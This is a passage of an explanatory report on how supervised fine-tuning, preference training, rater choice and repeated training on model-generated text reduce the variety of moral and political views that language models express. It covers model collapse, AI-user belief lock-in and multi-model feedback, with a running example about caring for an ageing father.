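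Later training removed most of the diversity that using several sources had preserved at SFT. DPO removed another 23% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct line, but only 4% from the Think line, which had less left. The finished models kept 34% and 38% of the base model's diversity. On PRISM, the 16 answers from either finished model had a Vendi score of 1.6, compared with 4.6 for the base model. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the SFT data affects when and how sharply diversity falls, but not how low it ends up. This fits the theory of preference training, which predicts strong narrowing even when a model starts with several views. A developer who widens the exemplars but leaves the preference stage unchanged may therefore gain little.

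The comparison has serious confounds. The Instruct line started from the finished SFT version of the Think line, not from the base model, so it had already imitated the two teachers. Part of its diversity may have returned simply because it trained on something new. The datasets also differ in content, since the Instruct set removes the long reasoning found in Think's exemplars and adds examples of calling software tools.

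The number of sources is also less clear than it looks. The GPT models named as Instruct's sources all come from OpenAI, and models from one company may share many views. DeepSeek R1 alone answered the general chat prompts in the Think set, so the two-teacher model may have had only one teacher for a question like the daughter's. The experiment thus compares two datasets that differ in more than the number of sources.

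Some of the lost diversity was also not worth keeping. A base model only continues text, so some of its 16 replies about the father might wander off the subject, and comparing embeddings would still count them as diverse. A language model judge preferred the finished models' PRISM answers to the base model's more than 90% of the time. The experimental line of Olmo 3 that skips SFT and DPO kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but the judge preferred its PRISM answers to the base model's only 52% to 63% of the time.

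For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the diversity lost by removing errors from the diversity lost by narrowing among correct answers. Narrowing made up less than 10% of the loss on one coding test and 83% on the test of following instructions. PRISM has no answer key, so the share due to narrowing is unknown there.

To check whether the reasoning format itself caused the narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. On PRISM, this raised diversity only from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model, so telling a reasoning model to reply at once did not recover most of the lost diversity.

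### Changing who rates the answers

Variety can also come from the people who judge answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts. On average, about three people rated each reply for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The raters disagreed about a reply in 85% of cases.

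The team then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups. They used equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 3.5 percentage points lower than training on men's. Liberals' ratings gave emotional awareness scores 4.9 points higher than conservatives', and White participants' ratings gave emotional awareness scores 4.6 points higher than Black participants'. These differences are statistically reliable but modest. By comparison, training on everyone's ratings cut toxicity by 24.2 points relative to a model with no fine-tuning.

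A demographic group is also a poor proxy for a viewpoint. When judging toxicity, members of the same group scored only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A panel of women alone might therefore split three ways about the father, even if a panel with equal numbers of men and women agreed.

The way the team combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. The next table shows how much each method reduced toxicity.

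| How the training data treated disagreement | Reduction in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings | 22.9 |
| Take the majority rating | 15.8 |
| Use one rater's answer | 14.6 |
| Keep only replies on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

Ali and colleagues argue that disagreement carries useful information and that inclusive methods can also make models safer. The results fit the first claim, but averaging, which leaves no record of who disagreed, worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Much of the gain may therefore come from using everyone's ratings to estimate a single score. The method that required full agreement also had far less to learn from, since raters fully agreed on only about 15% of replies, which would leave roughly 260 of the 1,761. Finer rating scales gave larger reductions, 24.2 points for a five-point scale and 19.8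 for a yes-or-no choice, which also suggests that the gain came from more detailed information.

These results don't show whether a model could express more viewpoints. Ali and colleagues generated answers at temperature zero, so each model gave one answer per prompt, which they scored for toxicity or emotional awareness. A model could become much less toxic and still recommend paid help to everyone with an ageing father. The study also compared one group with another, but did not test whether a mixed panel produces a wider range of answers than a single-group panel.

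### Training on the full spread of answers

The most encouraging result comes from changing what the model imitates. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.2 with one billion parameters, on the share of people who gave each answer to questions from OpinionQA, a set of 1,506 survey questions that Pew put to Americans. One question was what priority the government should give to spending more on education. About 54% of people called it a top priority, 34% an important but lesser one, and 8% a lower priority, while 4% opposed it. Jo trained the model on all four shares, whereas ordinary SFT would present one answer as correct.

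Jo compared the model's answers with people's using Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move along the answer scale for the two to match, multiplied by how far it would have to move. The distance averaged 0.22 for the original model. After training, it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on new ones, so the model had learned something about how opinion divides that carried over to questions it hadn't seen.

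Part of the improvement came from making the model less certain. Without retraining, a single temperature for all questions, chosen to best fit people's answers, reduced the distance to 0.17, which is a little over half of the total gain. Changing the temperature cannot affect which answer the model gives the highest probability, so the rest of the improvement probably includes some correction to how the model ranks the answers.

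The spread of answers also carried over between subjects. Jo trained separate models on eight topics, such as religion, gender and the environment, and tested each on the others. Training on one topic brought answers closer to people's on almost every other topic, with the largest gains between related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions. This suggests that a model can generalise from divided exemplars as well as from the uniform ones used in the one-sided experiments. But training on any set of divided answers may just teach a model to spread its probability more evenly. Jo did not compare the gains on other topics with the effect of changing the temperature, so we don't know how much of them came from this more even spread.

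A side effect of the training makes this explanation more plausible. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with one correct answer per question, the trained model became less certain and less accurate on nearly all topics. Jo suggests that training on answer letters for opinion questions confused the model about letters elsewhere. Whatever the cause, the model became more divided about facts as well as opinions, and it should not be more divided about a question such as the dose of the father's medicine. A developer who trains on divided answers would probably also need to include questions with settled answers, so that the model can learn the difference.

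In a second experiment, Jo used *Family Feud*, a game show in which 100 people answer open questions such as what people read besides books. The model now had to produce the answers itself. Before training, none of its answers matched any that people had given on about 30% of questions. After training, this fell to about 20% on new questions. The average mismatch between how often the model and people gave each answer fell from 0.74 to 0.67, where 1 means no overlap. This improvement was much smaller than on multiple-choice questions. Training on such short answers also made longer ones worse. The model broke off about a third of its stories early and more often repeated one about a girl in a village. It told a greater variety of jokes but left out the punchlines.

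These results come from one very small model, and OpinionQA covers American opinions without the reasons behind them. Jo also didn't train a model on the majority answers alone, using the same questions and number of training steps, to show how much of the effect came from including the minority's answers. The closest comparison is Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training on Pew questions, which pushed the default almost entirely to one group's position. But the two experiments used different models, questions and measures.

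### What an experiment on moral viewpoints would need

None of these studies isolates the effect of the number of moral viewpoints in SFT data. To do so, a developer could collect several hundred contested cases like the father's and write equally good answers from perhaps eight viewpoints. The developer would then train four models, on one, two, four and eight viewpoints, using the same cases and the same number of answers for each. A separate set of runs would keep the viewpoint fixed and compare answers by one writer with answers by many, to test whether the variety of sources also matters.

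The tests would have to cover new cases, requests for a particular view, and questions on which nearly everyone agrees. Testing each model again after ordinary preference training would also be important, because the differences between the Olmo 3 models had mostly disappeared by that stage. The final table compares the existing experiments.

| Study | What varied | What widened | What did not widen |
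|---|---|---|---|
| Dierking and colleagues, one-sided training and repair | One side of a value, then labelled examples of both | Ability to answer from either side, after the repair | Default answers, still 90% on one side |
| Dierking and colleagues, mixed labels | Share of preference labels on the other side | Default answers with 45% dissent | Default answers with 25% dissent |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Two teachers or several sources, along with other differences in the data | Diversity after SFT, especially in news summaries | Diversity of the finished models |
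| Ali and colleagues | Rater group, rating scale and treatment of disagreement | Range of answers not measured | Range of answers not measured |
| Jo | Training on the shares of people who gave each answer | Match with public opinion on new questions and topics | Plots of short stories, after training on game-show answers |

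## Repeated training on generated text and the loss of rare views

Developers increasingly train models on text that earlier models wrote, so a view that one model stops expressing may be missing from the next model's exemplars. Repeating this cycle can cause *model collapse*, in which models lose rare content and, in some settings, quality. This can happen even if every model imitates its training set perfectly, because a finite sample of text can miss a rare view by chance.

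### How chance removes a rare view

Suppose a developer has 100 letters about the father, each from a different source. Sixty recommend paid help at home, 28 recommend the care home, 10 recommend that he move in with his daughter, and two recommend that she move back in with him. A model learns these shares exactly and writes 100 new letters at a temperature of 1. A second model trains only on the new letters and writes 100 more for a third, and so on.

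Each new letter has a 98% chance of not expressing the rarest view, so the chance that none of the 100 expresses it is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The chance that the view has disappeared by the second round is 28%. Once no letter expresses it, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and it cannot return unless someone adds new data. The view that started at 10% has only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of disappearing in the first round.

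To follow all the views at once, let H be the chance that two letters drawn at random recommend different things. This is 1 − Σ p², where p is each view's share, and it starts at 0.55. When a model draws n letters, a view's expected share stays the same, but its actual share varies around that value with variance p(1 − p)/n, as Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, set out. Adding up these variances gives

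E[H in the next generation] = (1 − 1/n) H

With 100 letters, the lineage loses 1% of its diversity per generation on average, and half of it after 69 generations. With 10,000 letters, losing half takes about 6,900 generations.

The process stops only when one view is left. Population geneticists have studied the same process since the 1930s as the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation of a fixed-size population is a random sample from the one before. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) uses the term fixation for the end state, in which exactly one type survives. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) applies the comparison to language models, with words in place of genes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that an outcome's chance of being the survivor equals its starting share.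 So paid help would take over in 60% of lineages, and the daughter moving back in would take over in 2%. Chance therefore favours no view on average across many lineages, but a user talks to a model from one lineage, which has probably lost the rare view.

For samples of n letters, where n is at least 200, Benati and colleagues derive exp(−2np/τ) as the approximate probability that a view with starting share p has vanished by round τ. If 2% of 1,000 letters express a view, it has a 14% chance of being gone by round 20 and a 67% chance by round 100. With a million letters and the same share, the chance is negligible even after 1,000 rounds. For a given round, the probability depends only on np, the number of letters that express the view at the start, so a view found in ten letters out of a million is as likely to vanish as one found in ten out of a thousand.

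Benati and colleagues tested this on a small neural network that learned to predict a sequence with 30 possible states and then retrained on its own predictions, with 100,000 samples a round. Over 100 lineages, the first state vanished after 311 rounds on average, and the spread of these times closely matched the theory. Moral views don't divide as neatly into states. A model may learn the case for moving back in from letters about a sick brother or a widowed aunt, so it probably has more to learn from than just the letters about ageing fathers.

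### Losses that a larger sample does not prevent

Rare views are less likely to be lost by chance when the sample is larger. Low temperature and the selection of preferred answers also cause loss, but this loss always affects the same views and would continue even with unlimited data.

If each model in the lineage writes its letters at a temperature of 0.5, the sharpening compounds. Two rounds have the same effect as sampling the original letters once at 0.25, and three rounds the same effect as sampling once at 0.125. Paid help rises from 60% to 80% after one round, 95% after two and 99.8% after three. The sharpening also compounds at a milder temperature of 0.9, where ten rounds raise paid help to 89% and cut a move to the daughter's house from 10% to about 0.5%.

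Other common settings can remove a view in one step. In *top-p sampling*, software keeps the most probable options until their probabilities reach a chosen total and discards the rest. If the total is 95% and we treat the verdict as a single choice, the three most common views reach it, and no letter will tell the daughter to move back in. Xie and Hu warn that such settings remove rare outputs from the generated text, which then becomes the next model's training set.

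Selection can be just as persistent. Developers rarely train on everything a model writes, because filtering out bad answers improves quality. Suppose a judge keeps 60% of the letters that recommend paid help and 50% of the others. This slight preference raises the odds in favour of paid help by a fifth each round, so the share of letters recommending it grows from 60% to 90% in ten rounds.

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove a stronger result for a simplified model that represents the data as a bell curve. In each round the model generates new points, a filter keeps the fraction nearest a preferred target, and the next model learns from the kept points and all earlier data, including the original real data. The average moves to the target and the variance falls to zero. Keeping the old data slows the fall to a power law in the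 number of rounds but doesn't stop it, because the real data become an ever smaller share of the total.

The paper focuses mainly on institutions such as hospitals, which can check generated records only against their own patients and so discard realistic cases they have never seen. A developer who kept only letters resembling those of a few trusted columnists would make a similar mistake. Qiao and colleagues combine information from several institutions into a shared reference without pooling raw data, and report that this reduces the loss of diversity.

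The proof assumes a single target. If a judge scored letters only on clarity and honesty about downsides, and letters on every side did equally well, selection would narrow the range of writing quality without changing the share of letters that hold each view. So the danger for rare views depends on whether the judge also scores letters on the verdict they reach. A developer could check this before training by comparing how often the judge keeps letters from each viewpoint.

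### Replacing the old data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint and published the work in *Nature* in 2024. They distinguished an early stage, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from a late stage, in which it blends distinct parts of the original data into something that hardly resembles them. Their theory covered repeatedly sampling from a fixed list of outcomes, as in the letters example above, and repeatedly fitting a bell curve.

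They also tested a language model, OPT-125M, by fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text and then fine-tuning its successors on generated text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) re-examine the preprint's results in *Position*. The models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict human text, rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. Later models mostly wrote text that the original model considered likely, but they also produced some that it would never have written. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this experiment shows new errors appearing but does not show rare text disappearing. Their second point is debatable, because we would also expect a growing preference for likely text if rare text were being lost.

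In these experiments each generation's output replaced the previous training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that old text stays on the internet when new text appears. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size, and a fresh model trained either on the new stories alone or on the new stories plus all the earlier ones. When new stories replaced the old ones, error on held-out stories rose with every generation, and faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1. When the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. The larger training set explains only part of the benefit, because models trained on an equally large set of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

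A calculation for linear regression shows why. Each round of generated data adds fresh noise. If the data are replaced, all of this noise passes to the next model, and the error after n rounds is n times the error after the first. If the data accumulate, the i-th round is only 1/i of the training set, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i². The total is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

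times the first round's error. This never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow. After 100 rounds, replacement gives 100 times the original error and accumulation about 1.63 times.

Accumulation also prevents most of the loss of diversity due to chance in the letters, provided that the models write at a temperature of 1 and nobody selects among their letters. If the original 100 stay in the pool and each round adds 100 more, a later round can shift the shares only slightly. Over endless rounds, the expected loss of diversity totals about 0.6%, compared with 1% in each round when new letters replace the old ones. A view that started at 2% would typically end between 1% and 3%.

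If top-p sampling drops the rarest view every time, however, the pool holds 1,100 letters after ten rounds, and only the original two express that view. Its share has fallen from 2% to 0.18%. Adding fresh human letters helps only in proportion to their number. If they make up a tenth of each new training set and the generated letters never express the view, its share settles at about 0.2%.

It isn't obvious whether accumulation or replacement better fits the training of ethical judgment. Accumulation is more realistic for pretraining, because developers keep their old data, and Schaeffer and colleagues restrict their argument to pretraining. Fine-tuning sets are smaller, and a teacher model sometimes writes nearly all the exemplars in a category, as with the general chat answers for Olmo 3. That is closer to replacement, although the new model still starts with what it learned from human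 text in pretraining.

### Why average error can hide a lost view

The two sides of this debate often mean different things by "collapse". Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three concern error averaged over all the data, which may rise catastrophically, rise at all, or grow without limit. One concerns whether additional data still improve a model at the usual rate, and another concerns the appearance of invented content. The other three concern lost variety, where a model's outputs shrink towards a single point, lose or blend whole clusters of the original data, or stop covering rare cases in that data.

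The last of these, the disappearance of rare cases, applies most directly to a view that 2% of people hold. A view with 10% or 15% support might count as its own cluster. A model could lose that view by blending it with another, for example by always recommending that the father live at home and spend weekends with his daughter.

The same experiment can count as evidence for or against collapse, depending on how collapse is defined. In one study of generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the study called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

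Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic rise in average error is unlikely if real and generated data accumulate. But they expect models to lose some rare data and clusters, and say it is unclear how many and how quickly. They add that research had not yet connected the definitions based on variety to the choice between replacing and accumulating data. Their position paper shares several authors with the work on accumulation, yet it does not claim that the reassuring result extends to rare content. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) observes that, even for the overall distribution, general and realistic conditions under which repeated training would recover the true data remained unknown.

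A rare view can nearly disappear from a model's answers without a noticeable change in the model's average cross-entropy. Suppose a model gives the 2% view a probability of 0.2% and raises the others in proportion. The daughter is then ten times less likely to hear the view, but the model's cross-entropy on the verdict increases only from about 0.97 to 1.00. Averaged over a letter of 300 tokens, the increase is roughly 0.0001 per token, far too small to notice among ordinary differences between models.

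The image models that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on photographs of faces give an example of this. Under replacement, the generated faces eventually all looked alike. Under accumulation, error rose much more slowly and the models still produced both men and women, but they no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses and accessories.

### How the human data change the drift

A developer might hope that starting with more varied human exemplars would slow any loss of rare views from repeated training. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant test in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*. They divided tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs into 800 clusters that differed in quality, length and variety. Each cluster served as the human data for two lineages of 20 generations. Generated text made up a quarter of the text added each round in one lineage and an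 eighth in the other.

In every generation, the team fine-tuned a new base model with 1 to 2 billion parameters on texts from an accumulating pool, which they kept supplementing with new human texts. They then measured how much of the first generation's quality and semantic diversity remained at the end. A larger language model rated quality, and the team used embeddings to measure *semantic diversity*, or how much texts differ in meaning. *Lexical diversity* is the variety of the wording. The table gives regression coefficients for all 1,600 lineages together. A positive coefficient means that more of the original quality or diversity remained.

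| Property of the human texts | Semantic diversity kept | Quality kept |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | −0.001 (not significant) | +0.011 |
| Quality | +0.019 | +0.062 |
| Lexical diversity | −0.013 | −0.060 |
| Text length | −0.002 (not significant) | −0.133 |

Better writing and more varied meaning were associated with smaller harmful shifts, while more varied wording was associated with larger ones. If this also holds for moral exemplars, a developer gains little by collecting the same advice in many styles. But the numbers are better evidence of the direction of these associations than of their size, which depends on the scale used to measure each property.

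The result for semantic diversity is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In the combined analysis, clusters with more varied meanings kept more of their quality but no more of their diversity. When Kovač and colleagues analysed each dataset and mixing ratio separately, the coefficient for diversity was positive in all eight cases, but never above 0.03 and not always statistically reliable. Starting with more views may therefore leave a model with more at the end without slowing the rate of loss.

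The effects also stayed mostly within one kind of text. In lineages that mixed tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia, Kovač and colleagues found 21 significant links between a property of the human data and a later loss, but only three linked human data from one source to a loss in another. Adding varied encyclopedia articles about the family might therefore do little to preserve variety in a model's personal advice.

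They then studied political drift, using tweets by US senators in five mixtures, from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing. A language model rated each generated tweet's lean from 0 to 100. Lineages that began with an extreme lean on either side became more moderate. A moderate left lean grew stronger, while a moderate right lean turned into a left one. The shift to the left was stronger when they excluded neutral tweets, so they suggest that there are two separate tendencies, one towards neutrality and one towards the left.

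Tweets at both extremes also became less common and neutral ones more common, while the shares of moderate left and right tweets stayed about the same. The tweets remained political, so a change of subject doesn't explain the shift. The average lean can miss this kind of change, because a lineage could keep an average of 50 while losing the strongest positions on both sides. In the father's case, a similar drift would replace firm arguments for duty and for independence with letters that conclude "it depends".

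### How close the tests come to moral views

Among these experiments, the tests of political lean and stereotypes come closest to moral content. In the stereotype test, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human biographies covering 28 professions, then on five successive rounds of biographies that it had generated. They measured how unequally the model recognised professions in men's and women's biographies. When the model generated text by continuing the openings of human biographies, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. When it worked from a few complete examples instead, the score rose to 18.8 by the second round but fell to 13.5 by the fifth, when the model had also become worse at recognising professions in general.

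Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual measures show any damage. This happened in the first round of continued biographies, when the gap rose to 15.8 while the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, barely changed. After that, the MMLU score fell from 42% to 32% by the fifth round. The model's perplexity kept improving, but Proskurina and colleagues calculated it on each round's own training text, so it may only have improved because the generated biographies were becoming more predictable.

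When the link between nursing and women strengthens, a common association becomes more dominant. This resembles what happens to a majority view, but the association is not a moral judgment. Neither this study nor the one on senators' tweets tracked a verdict on a contested case, and the reasons for it, from one generation to the next. Both also used models far smaller than the ones people consult.

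A result on images suggests that such a test should track reasons as well as verdicts. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained models on pictures of clothing and accessories, in which bags were the rare category. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Random disturbances to the generated data had changed other items just enough to be classified as bags and had scattered the clearest examples.

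If moral views behave similarly, the number of letters labelled "family duty" could stay the same while their content changed. The letters might at first argue that a daughter owes her father a home, but after several generations of training only advise her to visit more often.

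## Feedback among several models and their users

Many models, and the people who consult them, now learn from a web that other models help to write. Variety might survive across models even if each model became narrow. Suppose one model always recommends paid help for the father, another always recommends the care home, and a third always recommends a move to his daughter's house. If each has a third of the users, the public hears three equally common views, just as it would from one model that gave each view a third of the time. The daughter, though, will hear a second view only if she consults a second model. And if one model attracted 90% of users, the public would hear mostly one view.

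### Models that train on one another's text

Variety across models may also be lost when they train on one another's output. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied this by splitting a fixed set of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of the same small model. Each copy trained on its share and then wrote continuations of Wikipedia passages. The researchers pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided them equally among the copies for further training, and repeated the cycle for ten rounds. The total amount of text was the same in every condition, so each of 16 models received a sixteenth as much as a single model did. They scored each group by its models' average perplexity on a fixed set of human-written Wikipedia text.

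A single model had the best average score over the first two or three rounds, depending on the model family, but groups of four did best over all ten. Groups of 16 started with the worst scores but improved, while the single model deteriorated quickly. When Hodel and West extended one experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising. It also rose with model size. When each model had about 350 million parameters instead of 125 million, groups of 16 did best over ten rounds, mainly because the larger single model deteriorated more. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with human text in each round helped the single model most but hardly changed the best number of models.

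Hodel and West suggest two reasons. First, a model has little to learn from text like its own output, but text from a model with different training may supply something it lacks. Second, splitting the data gives each model less generated text to absorb, which limits the damage once that text has become poor. Differences between the models seem to matter more than their number. Two identical copies that each trained on the full data declined much as a single model did, while a pair from two model families did better than a pair from the same family.

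The experiment tests nothing about values. A random split of Wikipedia gives 16 models different passages but no difference in outlook, and a model's average error can stay almost the same while a rare view disappears. The models are also tiny, and the main runs always generated highly probable text. Hodel and West treat the spread of perplexity scores across texts and models as a sign of variety, and even by this measure the larger groups did not stop the narrowing. The spread shrank between the first round and the last in every condition. A fresh model also did about equally well whether they trained it on the single model's writing or on that of the group of 16.

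Shuffling the pool would also remove the variety between models in the opening example. If the three models with fixed advice all retrained on a shuffled mixture of their letters and imitated it perfectly, each would give each of the three views a third of the time. The variety would then exist only within each model, where a low temperature or preference training could remove it. Differences between models probably last only if the models keep learning partly from different sources. In a side experiment, Hodel and West trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and tested each on text from its own source. From the first round, the pair did better than a single model trained and tested on both. A separate model for each moral tradition might work in a similar way, but the daughter would have to know which one to consult.

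### How a model and its users can count the same belief twice

Models and their users also learn from each other. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of this feedback loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They define *lock-in* as a belief becoming dominant and so persistent that contrary evidence hardly shifts it.

Everyone in their model estimates the same unknown number, such as the true cost of a year of paid help at home. The N agents are one AI and N − 1 users. In each round, every agent makes a new measurement with some random error and adds it to a private estimate. The agent's confidence is the *precision* of the estimate, which is the reciprocal of its variance. The private part of this precision, p, grows in proportion to the number of measurements.

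The agents then learn from one another. The AI reads every user's current belief and adds their confidence to its own, after multiplying each by a trust level λ₁, which represents how strongly it learns from preferences. Each user reads the AI's belief and adds its confidence to her own, multiplied by her trust λ₂. The users don't talk to each other. Total confidence, q, therefore changes as follows:

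q_AI(t+1) = p(t+1) + (N − 1) λ₁ q_user(t)

q_user(t+1) = p(t+1) + λ₂ q_AI(t)

Both sides mistakenly treat the other's belief as independent evidence. The AI's estimate already includes the daughter's, but she counts it as a second opinion. The AI then updates on her more confident belief as if it were new evidence. Substituting one equation into the other shows that the users' confidence returns to them two rounds later, multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

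If this product is below 1, the echo fades and new measurements gradually correct any mistake. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while the evidence from measurements grows only in proportion to time, so the earliest measurements dominate permanently. Qiu and colleagues prove that the shared belief then settles on a false value with probability 1. With 101 agents and a trust of 0.1 on each side, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. At exactly this threshold the belief still converges on the truth, but a trust of 0.11 on each side raises the product to 1.21 and produces lock-in. Qiu and colleagues also ran 15 simulations with the product at each of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The beliefs approached the truth at 0.9 and 1.0, though with too much confidence at 1.0, and settled on a false value in every run at 1.1.

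A false value in this sense can be very close to the true one. The locked-in belief is an average of everyone's measurements that gives most weight to the early rounds. With 100 users whose errors are independent, and a trust of 0.11 on each side, it would typically miss the truth by only a few per cent of one person's measurement error, although the group would be much too confident in it. The danger is greater if the early errors are shared, for instance if most users took their first figure from the same outdated website.

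The model also assumes that everyone is measuring the same number, so it doesn't allow for reasonable disagreement. To include it, we can suppose that each user's own experience points to a different answer. The table shows how much of a user's eventual belief comes directly from her own experience when the same equations are applied to 100 users and one AI.

| Trust on each side | (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | Weight of her own experience |
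|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 71% |
| 0.08 | 0.64 | 33% |
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 17% |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | falls towards 0 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | falls towards 0, faster |

Users' beliefs therefore become more alike well before the loop reaches the threshold. At a trust of 0.09, 83% of what each user believes comes from the AI's summary of everyone's beliefs.

The result depends heavily on how trust changes with the number of users. If trust stayed fixed, then with a million users, a trust of only 0.001 on each side would reach the threshold. But if the AI averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people trust each member of a large group less. Preference training also seems closer to averaging, since adding raters who split the same way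 does not widen the gap in reward.

The result also depends on assuming that users never allow for the AI having learned from them, and that the AI has no better source of information than they do. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking and abilities a model acquires independently of people may have the opposite effect, and they leave open which effect is stronger.

### Simulated users and real conversations

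Qiu and colleagues studied the loop in ordinary language by having GPT-4.1-nano play 100 agents with opinions taken from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. In each round, the agents consulted an authority, also played by GPT-4.1-nano, whose only information was the agents' beliefs. Another model scored each belief from 0 to 1.

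On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, they began in two opposed camps, and after 200 rounds nearly all were at about 0.9.

The instructions made this outcome more likely. They described the authority as an expert, told the agents how much to trust it, and required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, so an agent could not answer that the question was complex. The authority had to adopt one of the existing beliefs, and in the transcripts that Qiu and colleagues printed, it saw only the agent's belief and five others. Repeatedly choosing from such small samples tends to remove rare views by chance, as it did with the letters about the father. The simulation shows how a loop could produce agreement, but people who can hedge, argue with friends or ignore the expert might not converge the same way.

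Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They used language models to extract the concepts in each conversation and identify the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. They arranged all the concepts in a tree, grouping specific ones such as "prenatal checkup" under broader ones, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were in the tree. The score is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

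Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. Both changes were statistically significant. When the team included all concepts, diversity fell for both models. The team suggests that some increases may come from users discovering more things to do with a chatbot. Diversity also tended to fall as heavy users had more conversations and to rise among light users, but people who find a chatbot repetitive may stop using it, which would distort the comparison.

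In a second test, Qiu and colleagues checked whether the trend changed abruptly when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Gradual changes in who uses chatbots should not produce a sudden bend on that date. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches in the data. On one alternative measure, it turned upward at one switch, though not significantly. They also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for who they were and what language they wrote in. In all six variants of this analysis, new model versions were associated with lower diversity, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

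These data record which subjects people raise, not what they think about them, so they are weaker evidence about moral views than the word "value-laden" suggests. If half the users wrote that children must take in their parents and the other half wrote that they need not, the data would contain much the same concepts as if everyone agreed. Diversity could also fall without anyone changing their opinion if many people started asking about the same election.

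### When agents imitate a role model

Everyone in the lock-in simulation learns from a summary of the group, whereas *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?* (Liao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from an individual's conduct. GPT-4o played seven followers in a tribe with scarce food, some with cooperative aims at the start and others with selfish ones. Each day for 30 simulated days, the followers made a plan, acted, read a digest of what everyone had done, and revised their beliefs about which actions were worthwhile. A score from −4 to +4 compared how much they valued alliances and sharing with how much they valued exploitation and robbery. Liao and colleagues ran each version three times.

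The group converged when it included one consistently generous role model, called Elder Yuri. The selfish followers' average score rose from −0.16 in the first five days to 0.88 in the last five, and the cooperative followers' average rose from 0.26 to 0.90, so the gap between them shrank from 0.42 to 0.02.

In another version, Yuri, the group's only role model, began to exploit and rob on day 15. The cooperative and selfish followers both became less cooperative at first. The cooperative ones then recovered, while the selfish ones kept getting worse. Because the group had learned from only one source, it had no shared example left when Yuri changed, and its members fell back on the aims they had started with.

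A third version had two role models from the start, Yuri and a power-seeking warlord named Korg, and let the followers choose between them. The main effect was that both kinds of follower cooperated less than followers did with Yuri alone. This is weak evidence against using several exemplars, because Korg's robbery is bad conduct, not a reasonable alternative to Yuri's generosity. A closer test would use two decent role models who disagree, such as one who takes in his ageing father and one who pays for help at home.

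The followers also responded to how well the role model fared. When Yuri's generosity kept failing, the selfish followers' score barely moved, from −0.65 to −0.60. When they were told that his success was beyond their reach, or when the daily reflection was removed, their scores rose about half as much as in the original version. Any model that learns from stories of conduct runs a similar risk, since it may adopt advice that appears to have turned out well, whatever the advice's merits. For example, a daughter who took her father in and lost her job might have acted as well as one whose arrangement succeeded.

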